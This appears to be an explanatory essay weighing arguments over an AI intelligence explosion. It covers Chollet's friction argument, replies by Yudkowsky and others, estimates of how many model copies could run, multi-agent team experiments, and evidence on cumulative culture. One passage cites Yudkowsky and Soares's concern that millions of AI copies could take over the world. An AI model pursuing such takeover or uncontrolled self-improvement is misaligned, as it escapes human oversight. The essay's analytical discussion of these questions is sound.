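Chollet also writes that human brains "were never a significant bottleneck in the AI-design process". Yudkowsky finds this startling. He imagines AI researchers living in a virtual world where they think 1,000 times as fast as now and can use computers but can't do new experiments in physics or biology. He guesses that AI progress might be about 50 times as fast. The researchers would lose much of their advantage waiting for results, and they would have to choose smaller experiments that finished sooner. If today's researchers instead had computers 1,000 times as fast, he thinks progress would be at most 5 times as fast.

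These guesses imply an elasticity for each input, assuming it is constant over the whole range. If a thousandfold increase in thinking speed makes progress 50 times as fast, the elasticity is about 0.57. For computing speed, it is at most 0.23. By these estimates, thinking limits AI research more than computing does, though both matter.

The numbers are not based on data, and AI research now uses far more computing power than it did then, so fast thinkers might spend more time waiting. Even so, Chollet's claim that faster brains would make no significant difference is hard to believe. In the experiment, however, the whole field speeds up at once. If only one researcher out of ten thousand thought 1,000 times as fast, the total amount of thinking would rise by about 10 per cent. At the same elasticity, progress would be about 6 per cent faster, which would help a laboratory but would not amount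 to an intelligence explosion.

### Does civilisation improve itself in a straight line?

Chollet bases his claim that progress is linear mainly on science, which he regards as the nearest thing we have to a self-improving AI. Science produces computers and the internet, and these make science more productive. But in AI Podcast's *François Chollet*, he says that science uses exponentially more resources while making discoveries at a steady rate. The numbers of papers and patents have soared, but he thinks they mostly reflect how many people work in science. He prefers a measure from the physicist Michael Nielsen, who asked experts to rate the significance of discoveries made over the past century or more. By Chollet's account, the total significance of each period's discoveries stayed flat in physics, biology and medicine, when it should have risen if science were accelerating.

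Chollet explains the flat line by what he calls exponential friction. The first people in a new field make the easy discoveries, and their successors work harder for smaller ones. Newcomers must learn more before they can contribute, larger communities spend more effort on communicating, and experiments need more expensive equipment. He compares this to a device whose engine pushes harder the more it accelerates. Drag would limit its speed in air, and something else would limit it without air. He calls the argument an intuition and says he isn't trying to prove anything.

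In the essay he went further and wrote that no complex real-world system can keep multiplying itself by a constant factor. Yudkowsky answers that the world economy has done so, which required people to keep up the supply of every necessary input or find ways around shortages, such as poor medieval harvests. He accepts that all growth eventually meets physical limits, but those limits may be very high, just as a supernova's temperature is finite but still far too hot to survive.

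The growth of world output is a good counterexample to the claim about all complex systems, but it does not settle the claim about science, because an economy can grow exponentially while its scientists make discoveries at a steady rate. Yudkowsky broadly accepts that recent scientific progress has been linear. He blames human bureaucracies and the need for every newborn to learn everything from the beginning, whereas one machine could copy what another knows. Exponential growth at a constant rate would not be an intelligence explosion anyway, because an explosion requires the growth rate itself to rise.

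Chollet's picture of science leaves open what would happen if AI did the research. Suppose each new step takes twice as much effort as the one before. Human science can keep up a steady pace by doubling its workforce at regular intervals, which fits what he describes. If AI systems do the work, their number and ability may depend on the steps already taken. Progress then speeds up if each step more than doubles the available effort, and slows down if the increase is smaller. We can't tell from history which would happen, because scientific discoveries have never directly produced new scientists.

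Barak disagrees with Chollet. He argues that science has been accelerating because it uses its own results. Computer simulations help physicists, for example, and quantum physics helps engineers build better computers. He adds that a simulated population of fairly average people would speed up discovery if it were large and fast enough, although he expects acceleration to come from better tools and understanding. He gives examples but no measurements, so his view of the past is less well supported than Chollet's. His position is still coherent, because one can believe that civilisation does the inventing and also expect its progress to accelerate.

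More recent writers have found new reasons to expect friction. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan describes a "production-progress paradox", in which individual researchers become more productive while science as a whole slows down by most measures. He thinks AI makes this worse, because people who use similar models come to have similar ideas. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that models will become central to AI development but that friction will keep progress closer to linear than exponential. Neither argument depends on models being less able than people. If a million copies of one model tended to have the same blind spots, they would add less to research than a million people with different ones.

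### Machines that already improve machines

In *The intelligence explosion revisited*, Jebari and Lundborg (2018) distinguish "intelligence", an individual's cognitive capacity, from "techne", the wider ability to solve problems, including with the help of technology. An engineer with a computer and a modern laboratory has far more techne than an equally intelligent person with a stone axe. Techne has improved enormously over recorded history, though human intelligence has changed little.

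Jebari and Lundborg add that techne differs more from person to person than intelligence does. With such a wide spread, a machine whose techne improves at a steady rate would surpass the least capable people long before the most capable. They conclude that if machines overtake human techne, the change will probably be prolonged rather than explosive. They also infer that human organisations could keep AI under control.

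How long the overtaking takes depends on the machine's speed as well as the size of the gap. The gap between a beginner and a champion at Go is very wide, and AlphaGo Zero crossed it in three days. The distinction between intelligence and techne also creates a problem for anyone who uses it to argue against an explosion. If techne has grown so much while brains stayed the same, machines might acquire enormous techne without becoming more intelligent than people.

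The philosopher Magnus Vinding starts from the same observation about tools in *When Machines Improve Machines* (2020). Muehlhauser and Salamon had described a new kind of feedback that starts when an AI begins to improve its own intelligence. Vinding replies that people have always used the latest tools, together with all the older ones, to build the next. Software already performs calculations for designers that no person could do. He borrows an example from the technologist Ramez Naam, who in 2010 described the chip-maker Intel as a self-improving superintelligence. Intel's engineers use computers to design chips, and better chips make those computers faster, which helps with the next design. Despite this feedback, Intel's growth slowed in percentage terms as the company became larger.

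Vinding adds that even a company like Intel is a small part of the world economy and depends on the rest of it. He doubts that human programmers are the main thing holding AI back. Even if they were, he argues, putting a million times as many agents to work on software would soon make hardware and energy the limit. To overcome that limit, the agents would have to advance the whole economy, which nearly everyone is already working on. He therefore thinks that whether intelligence can explode depends on whether the economy can. He grants that economic growth has sped up sharply in the past but thinks recent trends in growth and in computer hardware give reason to doubt that it will do so again.

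Vinding also doubts that "intelligence" is a single thing that could explode. In a separate essay, he compares it to a country's gross domestic product, a useful number that depends on many different activities. Nobody expects a country's output to grow explosively once it passes some critical level. Yudkowsky dismisses this kind of objection. He points out that people have nuclear weapons and octopuses don't, and he doesn't mind what others call that difference.

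The slowing growth of large companies is weak evidence about AI. A company that already sells to most of its market can't keep growing at its old rate, however good its products are. Intel also still depended on people who thought at ordinary human speed. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, a November 2026 essay by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, draws a distinction that clarifies the difference. In weak recursion, a technology is an important input to better versions of itself, as when smiths used iron tools to make more iron or railways carried the materials for new track. In strong recursion, a technology plans and builds its successor without help. According to the essay, weak recursion is the historical norm and strong recursion has, as far as we know, never happened. Even people don't do it, since parents pass on knowledge but don't design their children's brains.

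All of Vinding's examples are cases of weak recursion. They provide little evidence about how quickly strong recursion would proceed if machines ever achieved it, because the slow human part of the loop would be gone. His argument about hardware and energy is less affected, since an AI that could design its successor unaided would still need chips to run it on. Naam now bases his doubts on data about AI and relies less on comparisons with companies. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), he estimated that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He still expects AI to advance faster than almost any other technology.

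### What Chollet has said since

Chollet has changed his mind about general intelligence, or at least about how to use the phrase. In June 2024 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*, that people do have general intelligence, meaning the ability to master an unfamiliar problem quickly from very little data. He also said that differences in intelligence between people are mostly genetic and that no amount of training would turn someone of low intelligence into Einstein. From this he concluded that AI needs a better design as well as more data.

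That differs greatly from the essay's picture of the brain as one cog in a larger machine. If no amount of training can make up for a poor design, the design of an individual mind matters a great deal. In the same interview, though, Chollet said that AI had progressed faster around 2015, when about a thousandth as many people worked on it, because they explored more directions. This agrees with his older view that each additional researcher contributes less. It also suggests that some of the friction comes from a lack of variety, which people could remedy.

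By 2026 Chollet was trying to build such a design himself, as he discussed in Lightcone's interview *How François Chollet Is Building A New Path To AGI* (2026). According to Summify's summary of the interview, *François Chollet*, he expects artificial general intelligence by about 2030. He thinks it might be a program of fewer than 10,000 lines that works on a large base of knowledge, and he wants systems that can keep improving without constant human engineering.

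A small program with a large store of knowledge still resembles Chollet's 2017 picture of a modest brain inside a rich civilisation. But it could make self-improvement easier, because a system could read and rewrite 10,000 lines of its own code much more readily than it could edit the billions of numbers in a language model. This weakens the argument that an AI could no more design a better AI than a single person could. It doesn't commit Chollet to predicting an intelligence explosion, though, since the bottlenecks he described could slow down a very capable system too.

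### An explosion made of many minds

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, three Google researchers, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), accept much of Chollet's premise but draw nearly the opposite conclusion. They reject the idea of a single mind that lifts itself to godlike intelligence, and they consider it unclear what "human scale" means, because human intelligence already belongs to groups. In their account, each earlier intelligence explosion produced a new and larger thinking group without improving the individual brain. Language let people build on knowledge that none of them could have recreated alone. Writing, law and bureaucracy let institutions plan over longer periods than any of their members could. A Sumerian scribe who kept the grain accounts did not understand what the accounting system did for the economy as a whole, so the system was in a practical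 sense more intelligent than he was.

Evans and colleagues place AI next in this series. Language models learn from the written record of human social life, and people now work with them in changing combinations. One person may direct many agents, or one AI may serve many people. An agent with a hard problem can make copies of itself, give each a part of the work and combine the results. They expect eight billion people to interact with hundreds of billions, and eventually trillions, of agents, so that intelligence grows as a city does.

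Part of their evidence comes from inside single models. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. An earlier study by some of the same researchers examined these steps in two such models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and found that the text often resembled a debate between different points of view, with questions and corrections. The researchers then encouraged this kind of conversation and concluded that it accounts for the models' greater accuracy on hard problems. The debates appeared as a result of developers rewarding correct answers, though nobody had trained the models to debate.

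If one model can usefully argue with itself, the contrast between an individual and a civilisation is less clear, because the model gets some of the benefits of a group without any other members. Those benefits are probably limited, since all the voices come from the same training and may share the same mistakes. Internal debate can catch errors in reasoning, but the model would still need new experiments to answer questions that existing evidence doesn't settle.

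Chollet expects AI to feed into civilisation's existing loop without changing its pace much, whereas Evans and colleagues expect a change as great as the arrival of language or writing. Chollet also thinks every additional researcher adds to the communication overhead. Evans and colleagues see disagreement among many participants as a resource if good institutions organise it, and they want people to put as much effort into designing institutions for agents as into designing the agents.

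They use "explosion" to mean a transition to a larger kind of thinking group, which is not quite what Good had in mind. They offer no growth rate and no mechanism that would make each advance arrive sooner than the last, and they even say that in a real sense the explosion is already here. Such transitions can be slow, as the changes that followed the invention of writing took thousands of years. A transition made of software could go much faster, because new agents start in seconds and need no childhood. It also need not involve the whole of society, since a single company with enough chips could run a very large population of agents.

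## The case that copying turns one system into a population

Even if Chollet is right that only something like a civilisation can invent a mind, an intelligence explosion could follow soon after the first human-level system, because the system is software and a company with enough computers could soon run millions of copies. On this middle view, those millions may be enough to start an explosion even though one system is not.

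Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make this case in *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, a reply to readers' questions that accompanies their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that getting computers to do a task at all is the hard part, and that speed and volume soon follow. For a few years only the most powerful computers could recognise speech, and then ordinary ones could. A company can likewise copy a trained AI onto every suitable computer it has. Yudkowsky and Soares are mainly concerned with whether AI could take over the world, and they expect that once AI is clever enough to do so with a million copies, a million copies will soon be running. The same reasoning applies to an intelligence explosion that needs a million AI researchers.

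They estimate that about 200,000 instances, or running copies, of OpenAI's GPT-5 were at work at any moment in August 2025, and they compare these to a small nation. They put little weight on the comparison, because they doubt that one instance will ever be much like one person. They also acknowledge that the instances don't all work together.

### Bostrom's two baselines

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished a human baseline from a civilisation baseline, where one AI system is as capable as all of humanity. He pictured AI passing the human baseline first, according to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide by the researcher Katja Grace. He placed the "crossover", after which most of the AI's further improvement comes from its own work, between the two baselines.

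Bostrom's human baseline is a representative adult with the information and tools available in a developed country, so it already includes some of what Chollet says a lone brain lacks. Bostrom fixed both this baseline and his civilisation baseline at their 2014 levels. Civilisation has kept improving since, partly by using AI, so an AI that passed the civilisation baseline might still be less capable than the civilisation around it.

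Bostrom thought AI would probably go from human level to far beyond humanity within years at most, and possibly minutes. One reason was that a project can grow quickly by buying more hardware. Grace found this argument weak. If extra hardware were cheap and useful, she wrote, developers would already have bought it on the way to human level. She also thought attracting more effort was very different from growing to rival the whole world in producing what the project needed.

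Her point about hardware is weaker for systems that take far more computing to train than to run, because the chips that trained such a model can afterwards run many copies of it. If the first human-level system instead needed a whole data centre to do one person's thinking, its owner would need a second data centre to run a second copy.

### How many copies could run

A count of running copies says little about how much work they do. Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025), in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, measured output instead. They estimated that GPT-5 produced about 19 trillion tokens a day, where tokens are the fragments of words that language models read and write. They then compared this with a person's working day in two ways:

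- A person who thinks at 380 words a minute for eight hours gets through about 240,000 tokens. By that standard, GPT-5 did the work of about 80 million people.
- On software tasks that take people an hour, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens. By that standard, it did the work of between 2.4 million and 24 million people.

Combining the two gave about 7 million "digital workers", with a 90 per cent interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. The figure covers only tasks that GPT-5 could already do.

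Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, at the end of 2025, up from 386,000 a year earlier. The estimate of 7 million workers assumed 1.1 million H100s, so the same method would give about 11 million workers for the end of 2025 if newer models used no more computing per task. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), a less authoritative article on a personal website, estimates only 6.8 million for the whole world in early 2026. It assumes each one produces 57.6 million tokens a month, roughly 12 times the output of the fast-thinking person above.

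These totals could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. Even so, Epoch AI roughly estimates that the leading AI companies together employ only about 10,000 people, and the low end of its range for digital workers is 40 times that. Money may not be a major obstacle either. Denain and colleagues put the cost of an hour's debugging at $50 to $100 for a human engineer and $1 to $10 for GPT-5. At those prices, a million digital workers would cost $2 billion to $20 billion for a 2,000-hour year. But the estimate of 7 million includes all the chips OpenAI uses to run its models, including those that serve customers. The company would have to divert about a seventh of that capacity to assign a million workers to research.

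Some people already direct small groups of agents. According to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work*, by June 2026 the heaviest 1 per cent of the company's own daily users of Codex, its coding agent, regularly ran more than 60 hours of agent work a day.

### What extra researchers add

Doubling the number of researchers usually less than doubles progress, because some of them repeat each other's work. Economists represent this with an exponent, λ (lambda), known as the duplication penalty. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, calls it the "stepping-on-toes parameter". If N equally able researchers work in parallel and nothing else changes, then:

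pace of progress ∝ N^λ

λ is greater than 0 and at most 1. At 1 there is no duplication, and the smaller λ is, the more effort goes to waste.

If a field has 10,000 researchers and λ = 0.5, the pace of progress is proportional to the square root of their number. One more human-level worker then speeds up progress by only 0.005 per cent, as in the earlier example of elasticity. Increasing the workforce a hundredfold, to a million, makes progress 10 times faster, even though each worker contributes on average only a tenth as much as each of the original researchers did.

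The table shows the same field with other values of λ.

| λ | Gain from one extra worker | Pace with a million workers | Workers needed to double the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 100 times | 20,000 |
| 0.7 | 0.007% | 25 times | 27,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.005% | 10 times | 40,000 |
| 0.3 | 0.003% | 4 times | 101,000 |

For every value of λ in the table, a single human-level system makes almost no difference, so its arrival can't trigger an intelligence explosion by itself. That depends on how soon there are tens of thousands of them. Every number in the last column is below 400,000, the low end of Epoch AI's range for one company in 2025. The threshold may therefore be the size of a research field, but AI could still reach it soon after matching one person.

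This assumes that there is enough hardware to run the workers. They would also need chips for their experiments, and a chip can't run a researcher and an experiment at the same time. And a tenfold pace would have to keep rising to count as an explosion.

The value of λ for AI copies is also uncertain. A company might reduce duplication by running fewer copies at higher speed, because the λ penalty applies only to parallel work.

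### Do a million copies make a civilisation?

The formula treats researchers as interchangeable, so enough weak ones can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli rejects this because it implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. He finds that implausible, so his own model treats what AI can do separately from how much AI a given amount of computing can supply.

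A million copies of a system that can't judge which experiments are worth running may just run a million poor experiments. A system that matched a capable researcher would not have that weakness, but its copies would all be equally capable, while a human field has a few people who are far better than the rest. But if a system ever became as good as Radford, its owner could run a million copies of it.

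In his reply to Chollet for MIRI, Yudkowsky notes that Garry Kasparov beat "the World" at chess, even though the World's thousands of players had an online forum and four chess masters to lead them. He concludes that people often combine their abilities badly, probably because speech passes so little information between brains. He uses the match to argue that one strong mind can beat a great many weaker ones. That is awkward for anyone whose argument relies on a great many copies, because it suggests that making one mind slightly better can be worth more than adding thousands of others.

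Chess puts crowds at an unusual disadvantage, though, because the World could play only one move at a time. It couldn't try a thousand moves and keep the best, but a research field can do something like that with experiments.

Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose N advisers each estimate a quantity, and the correlation between any two advisers' errors is ρ. Averaging their estimates is then as accurate as averaging this many independent ones:

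N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

If ρ is 0.2, ten advisers are worth about 3.6 independent ones, and a million are worth only 5. The formula applies when advisers pool their judgement, not when they divide up work, so a million copies can still write a million different programs. Human experts share mistakes too, but copies of one model have all had exactly the same training.

Variety can also decline as a group grows. *Scaling Multi-Agent Systems with Prospect-State Propagation* (2026) reports a simulation in which going from 100 agents to 500 barely changed a score for realism, from 81.8 to 82 per cent, but lowered a measure of the agents' diversity from 43.2 to 33.3 per cent. A different design with 500 agents scored 85.3 per cent for realism and 56.9 per cent for diversity, so the loss of variety depends partly on how developers build the system.

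Copies also have advantages over a human workforce. Each starts with everything the model learned in training and can read another copy's notes far faster than a person could. Denain and colleagues add that millions of AI workers could pool what they learn on the job and so gain missing skills very quickly. Copies don't get tired, though they can stop making progress. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave agents a machine-learning task with a maximum score of 100. The average agent scored 52.0 after six hours and 52.7 after twelve. Two agents that shared notes for six hours did better than one that worked for twelve.

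### A society inside one model

Some variety may already exist within a single copy. Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) gave 8,262 problems to two reasoning models and several ordinary ones, then had another AI model label the written reasoning. Their study, *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, is the one behind Evans and colleagues' claim about internal debate. After allowing for the length of the text and the difficulty of the problem, DeepSeek-R1 was about 35 percentage points more likely than DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model built on the same base, to ask questions and then answer them, and 21 points more likely to shift perspective.

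To test whether such habits improve reasoning, the researchers found a pattern of internal activity in a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1 that goes with expressions of surprise in conversation, such as "Oh!". They then gave the model 1,024 puzzles in which it had to combine given numbers to reach a target. When they strengthened the pattern, accuracy rose from 27.1 to 54.8 per cent. When they pushed it the other way, accuracy fell only to 23.8 per cent.

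The increase is large, but the altered model also checked its work much more often, which may have helped as much as the conversation did. The small drop when the model was altered in the opposite direction suggests that it had not been relying heavily on this conversational pattern. The experiment supports the idea that one model can gain something by arguing with itself, at least on arithmetic puzzles.

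### Experiments with teams of agents

Several experiments in 2026 compared copies that work together with copies that work alone. The clearest success for teamwork comes from Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*. They gave identical agents a shared folder in which to post findings and failures, with no manager or assigned roles. The agents, all running Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, played the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, a test in which players must work out the rules for themselves. Teams of five completed 8.0 per cent of their games. Groups of five agents working separately completed 2.2 per cent, even though a game counted as completed if any one of the five succeeded. It took 33 separate agents to match a team of five, and 13 to match a team of three.

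A single agent succeeded less than 1 per cent of the time, so a team of five did more than eight times as well. If there were a duplication penalty, five agents should do less than five times as well as one. However, all the teams' wins came from four of the games, and success rates in games don't measure the pace of research.

The researchers also set a task closer to AI research, which was to write the smallest program that could recognise handwritten digits with at least 99.4 per cent accuracy. In 96 hours, a team of four agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced one of 1,957 bytes. The best human solution was 2,461 bytes, and the best from an agent working alone was 3,160. But separate agents did better than teams when computing was scarce, because coordinating uses some of it. On a set of command-line tasks where agents could not reliably tell which partial solution was better, a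 team of two did no better than two separate attempts.

Wang and colleagues tried much larger groups, running up to 100 copies of Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model, for 12 hours on tasks that ranged from speeding up chip software to writing formal proofs. A program scored every attempt, and only the best one counted. Ten separate teams of ten beat 100 solo agents on 10 of the 12 tasks and scored 27 per cent higher on average across all 12. On the four tasks where the researchers also tried a single team of 100, the ten small teams beat it by 8 to 30 per cent. The single team did worse with 100 members than with 64 on all four tasks, and on two of them the team of 100 did worse than the best of 100 solo agents.

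Imitation seems to be part of the reason. In one run, six of eight teammates resubmitted a colleague's new best solution within ten minutes. Such copying helps a small team, but it can lead a large one to settle on one approach too early. The evidence on the largest teams is thin, with one to five runs for each size. Their forum index also listed only the newest and unread posts, so a better forum might have helped.

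Keeping the agents apart has limits of its own. Wang and colleagues explain them with a simple formula for the expected best score from N independent attempts:

expected best = μ + σ a(N)

Here μ is the average score, σ is the standard deviation of the scores (their typical spread), and a(N) is how many standard deviations above average the best of N attempts usually scores. If the scores follow a bell curve, a(N) is about 2.5 for 100 attempts and 4.9 for a million, so making ten thousand times as many copies less than doubles the gain from picking the best attempt. Copies gain far more if they work on different problems or build on each other's results.

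On three tasks in this experiment, teams in which a manager assigned the work did worse than both leaderless teams and solo agents, because the workers had to wait for the manager and could share findings only through it. A lead agent worked better in *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (Samway, D'souza and colleagues, 2026). The paper's main test gives agents a finished program and its documentation but not its code, and asks them to write a program that behaves the same way. Teams beat a solo agent but cost three to seven times as much and, with GPT-5.6 Sol, took 1.4 to 3.8 times as long. Results kept improving as the lead added workers to explore and plan, but adding more than four workers to write or test code brought no further improvement. More programmers split the code into more files, which the lead had to fit together.

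The same study offers some support for Tadepalli's point about first-year students. When a strong lead model used a cheaper, weaker model for planning, it got 47.5 per cent of the gain from a team of only strong models for 13.9 per cent of the extra cost. When it used the weaker model to write code, the result was worse than if the strong model had worked alone. Yet Wang and colleagues found that teams of their small model beat GPT-5.6 Sol on four of eight tasks at equal cost. Numbers made up for lower ability on those tasks because an automatic scorer could pick out the rare good attempt. Without a scorer, recognising the good attempt also takes ability.

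Other studies found smaller benefits or none. In *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026), a team given two to three times the computing of a single agent only matched its score. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that agents building web applications were most efficient in groups of about eight, measured by tokens used per agent. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compared 260 combinations of models, tasks and team designs, and found that the wrong kind of coordination for a task makes results worse.

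A group of eight or ten is much smaller than a research field, but human fields also consist largely of small groups that work separately and read each other's results, and a million copies could organise themselves in the same way. But Park and colleagues' run lasted only four days, and the agents received automatic scores that showed whether they were making progress. A research field made up of AIs would have to build on its own results for months or years, and the AIs would often have to judge for themselves which results were sound.

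## Whether human ability lies in brains or in accumulated culture

Both sides of the argument try to explain why people have built cities and computers while chimpanzees, their close relatives, have not. One side credits a better brain and argues that a somewhat better artificial mind might bring another jump of the same kind. The other mainly credits cumulative culture, the knowledge and technique that people pass on and add to over generations, which lets everyone use things no one could have invented alone. If that is right, a clever machine would be one more contributor to this shared knowledge, as Chollet expects.

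Yudkowsky's evidence from the growth of the brain supports the view that human ability lies in brains, but the timing of civilisation fits that view less well. A good brain may be necessary for civilisation, but it did not produce one quickly. People with brains much like ours have existed for at least 200,000 years, but farming began only about 12,000 years ago, around the end of the last ice age. Neanderthals had brains as large as ours and never farmed.

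In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, the best-known advocate of the second reading, describes European explorers who starved where local people lived well. One example is Sir John Franklin's expedition of 1845. Ice trapped its two ships near King William Island in the Canadian Arctic, and all 129 men died in a region where the Netsilik Inuit raised families. The ships carried more than a thousand books, but the men lacked the Netsilik's skills for living there, such as hunting seals through holes in the ice. Another example is the Burke and Wills expedition, which ran out of food in the Australian interior in 1861. The explorers copied the local Yandruwandha people in eating nardoo, a fern, but skipped steps that make it safe, and they wasted away despite eating plenty of it. John King, the party's only survivor, lived because the Yandruwandha took him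 in.

Henrich chose cases that suit his argument, and a region that fed small bands of hunters might not have fed 129 sailors, whatever they knew. Still, the stories show how little an intelligent adult can work out alone in a few months, and how much faster it is to learn than to invent. Roald Amundsen spent two winters on King William Island from 1903, learned from the Netsilik and survived.

### Toddlers and apes

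In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) studied children too young for school to test whether humans have more general intelligence than apes or specialise in learning from others. The children should beat apes at everything if the difference is general intelligence, but mainly at social tasks if it is learning from others.

The researchers gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. Some tasks were physical, such as keeping track of a hidden reward or using a stick to reach one. Others were social, such as copying a solution or working out what someone was trying to do. On the physical tasks, children and chimpanzees both got about 68 per cent right and orangutans about 59 per cent, though chimpanzees did better than the children at using the stick. On the social tasks,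 the children got about 74 per cent right and the apes between 33 and 36 per cent.

The cultural explanation predicts this pattern, but the tasks may be too coarse to detect differences in general intelligence. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* (Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer, 2012) reports that 18 macaques and baboons did about as well on them as apes. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports a similar result for ravens. The chimpanzees were also ten years old on average, so a defender of general intelligence can argue that a toddler who already matches them will soon overtake them. By then the child will have had years of teaching, which makes the two explanations hard to separate.

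A talent for learning from others is also a property of the brain, and Henrich thinks culture and brains drove each other. In his account, once there were useful skills to copy, better learners had more children, and their larger brains could hold more skills. Most species never start this loop, because a big brain uses a lot of energy and brings little benefit while there is nothing worth copying.

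### Do larger populations have better tools?

If culture did most of the work, the number of people who learn from each other should matter a great deal. Henrich made this precise in a 2004 model. Everyone in a new generation tries to copy the most skilled person in the one before. Most copies are worse than the original, but a few are better. If N people try, skill changes in each generation by an average of:

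−α + β(0.577 + ln N)

Here α is how far a typical copy falls short, and β measures how much copies vary. Skill holds steady when the number of learners, N, equals e^(α/β − 0.577), which is about 83 if α/β is 5 and about 616 if it is 7. In a smaller group the skill decays, even though nobody has become less intelligent. Henrich sums this up in a news story republished by the History News Network, saying that for making complex tools "it's better to be social than smart".

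He built the model to explain Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia about 12,000 years ago. By his account, the Tasmanians had only about 24 kinds of tool when Europeans arrived, while people on the mainland had hundreds more. In *The empirical case against the "demographic turn" in Palaeolithic archaeology*, Collard, Vaesen and colleagues (2016) traced the mainland figure to a rough guess that pooled several tribes. Systematic counts of food-getting tools exist for five Aboriginal peoples and range from 11 to 16. The Tasmanians had 11, the same as the Tiwi of northern Australia. The only tools the Tasmanians definitely gave up were bone points, which are easier to make than the canoes and baskets they kept.

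The model also depends on whom people copy. In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (Vaesen, Collard and colleagues, 2016), simulations show no effect of population size if children learn only from a parent or copy whatever is most common. Field studies suggest that people in small societies learn mainly from their parents.

The best evidence for Henrich's view comes from the Pacific. In *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania*, Kline and Boyd (2010) compared the fishing tools of ten island societies around the time of early European contact. Larger populations had more kinds of tool, and their tools had more parts. The number of kinds ranged from 13 on Malekula, which had about 1,100 people, to 71 in Hawaii, which had about 275,000. Hawaii had about 250 times as many people as Malekula and between five and six times as many kinds of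 tool.

A later study of 40 farming and herding groups, *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, also found that population predicted the number of tools, accounting for about 27 per cent of the variation. But Collard and colleagues counted eight studies that tested population against at least one rival explanation, and only these two supported the population explanation. The other six were all on hunter-gatherers, and most of them found that tools were more complex where food supplies were riskier. Larger farming societies also have more specialists, such as smiths and carpenters, which could explain the link between population and tools without Henrich's mechanism.

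Laboratory experiments have given mixed results too. Muthukrishna, Shulman and colleagues, in *Sociality influences cultural complexity* (2014), had people learn from either one or five members of the previous "generation". Over ten generations of an image-editing task, only those with five teachers improved. In a second experiment, the first generation was trained to tie knots expertly, and the skill then declined faster among people with one teacher than among those with five.

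*Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (Fay, De Kleine and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment in which 543 students made paper planes. When each student saw one predecessor's plane, flight distance increased by 1.21 metres over eight generations, but it showed no clear improvement when they saw two or four. Fay and colleagues think that too many examples overloaded the students' memory. They point out that Muthukrishna's learners could pick out the most successful teacher and mostly ignore the rest.

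Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from the same data set. *Bigger groups make better tools* (Science News Explores) reports an experiment with 366 male students, from which the researchers concluded that larger groups do better. *Group size and cultural complexity* (Andersson and Read, 2014) reanalyses the results and concludes that larger groups do worse.

Whether learners can choose their teachers may explain some of the conflict. In *Complex cognitive algorithms preserved by selective social learning*, 3,450 people in 20 populations passed on methods for sorting numbers over 12 generations. Complex methods survived when learners could choose whom to copy. Without that choice, simpler and less effective methods often replaced them. The benefit of a larger group seems to depend on how it finds and keeps its best ideas. In *What makes us smart*, Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023) give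 political, legal and scientific institutions much of the credit for this. A million copies of an AI would need something similar. The AI team of 100 did worse than ten teams of ten, which suggests that the copies won't get it automatically.

### What the step from chimpanzee to human implies

Yudkowsky thinks the biological step from chimpanzee to human was small but had enormous effects, so a modest improvement in AI might too. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano replied in a 2018 essay, "Takeoff speeds", that natural selection had not favoured skill at science, technology or building up culture in chimpanzees. Simple changes that would have made them much better at these things could therefore, he argued, go unused for millions of years. Once those abilities began to help with survival and reproduction, selection started to favour them and progress was fast.

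AI developers want useful systems at every stage, so Christiano expects them to find such changes early and improve on them in steps. He expects that before anyone can train an extremely powerful AI, someone will have trained a slightly worse one that has already changed the world.

Yudkowsky replied in a 2021 debate that before evolution produced humans, it produced *Homo erectus*, a slightly worse human that did not build a slightly worse civilisation. A reader of the debate noted that *Homo erectus* appeared about 2 million years ago, about 0.05 per cent of the time since life began, and calculated that the same share of the 65 years since AI became a field is about twelve and a half days. Yudkowsky called this a good imitation of his reasoning. It is a weak forecast, because nobody has shown that AI research passes through the same stages as evolution in the same proportions, but it does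 show how a slightly worse predecessor could exist and still give almost no warning.

The disagreement is about whether developers could overlook an important ability and leave it as undeveloped as natural selection did. If Henrich is right that this was the ability to accumulate culture, Christiano's side gains some support. A species can go from no cumulative culture to some only once, and most of the gain may come from that change. An AI slightly better than people at building up knowledge would join an existing civilisation, which the first humans could not do, and it might resemble a brilliant professor whom a company could copy.

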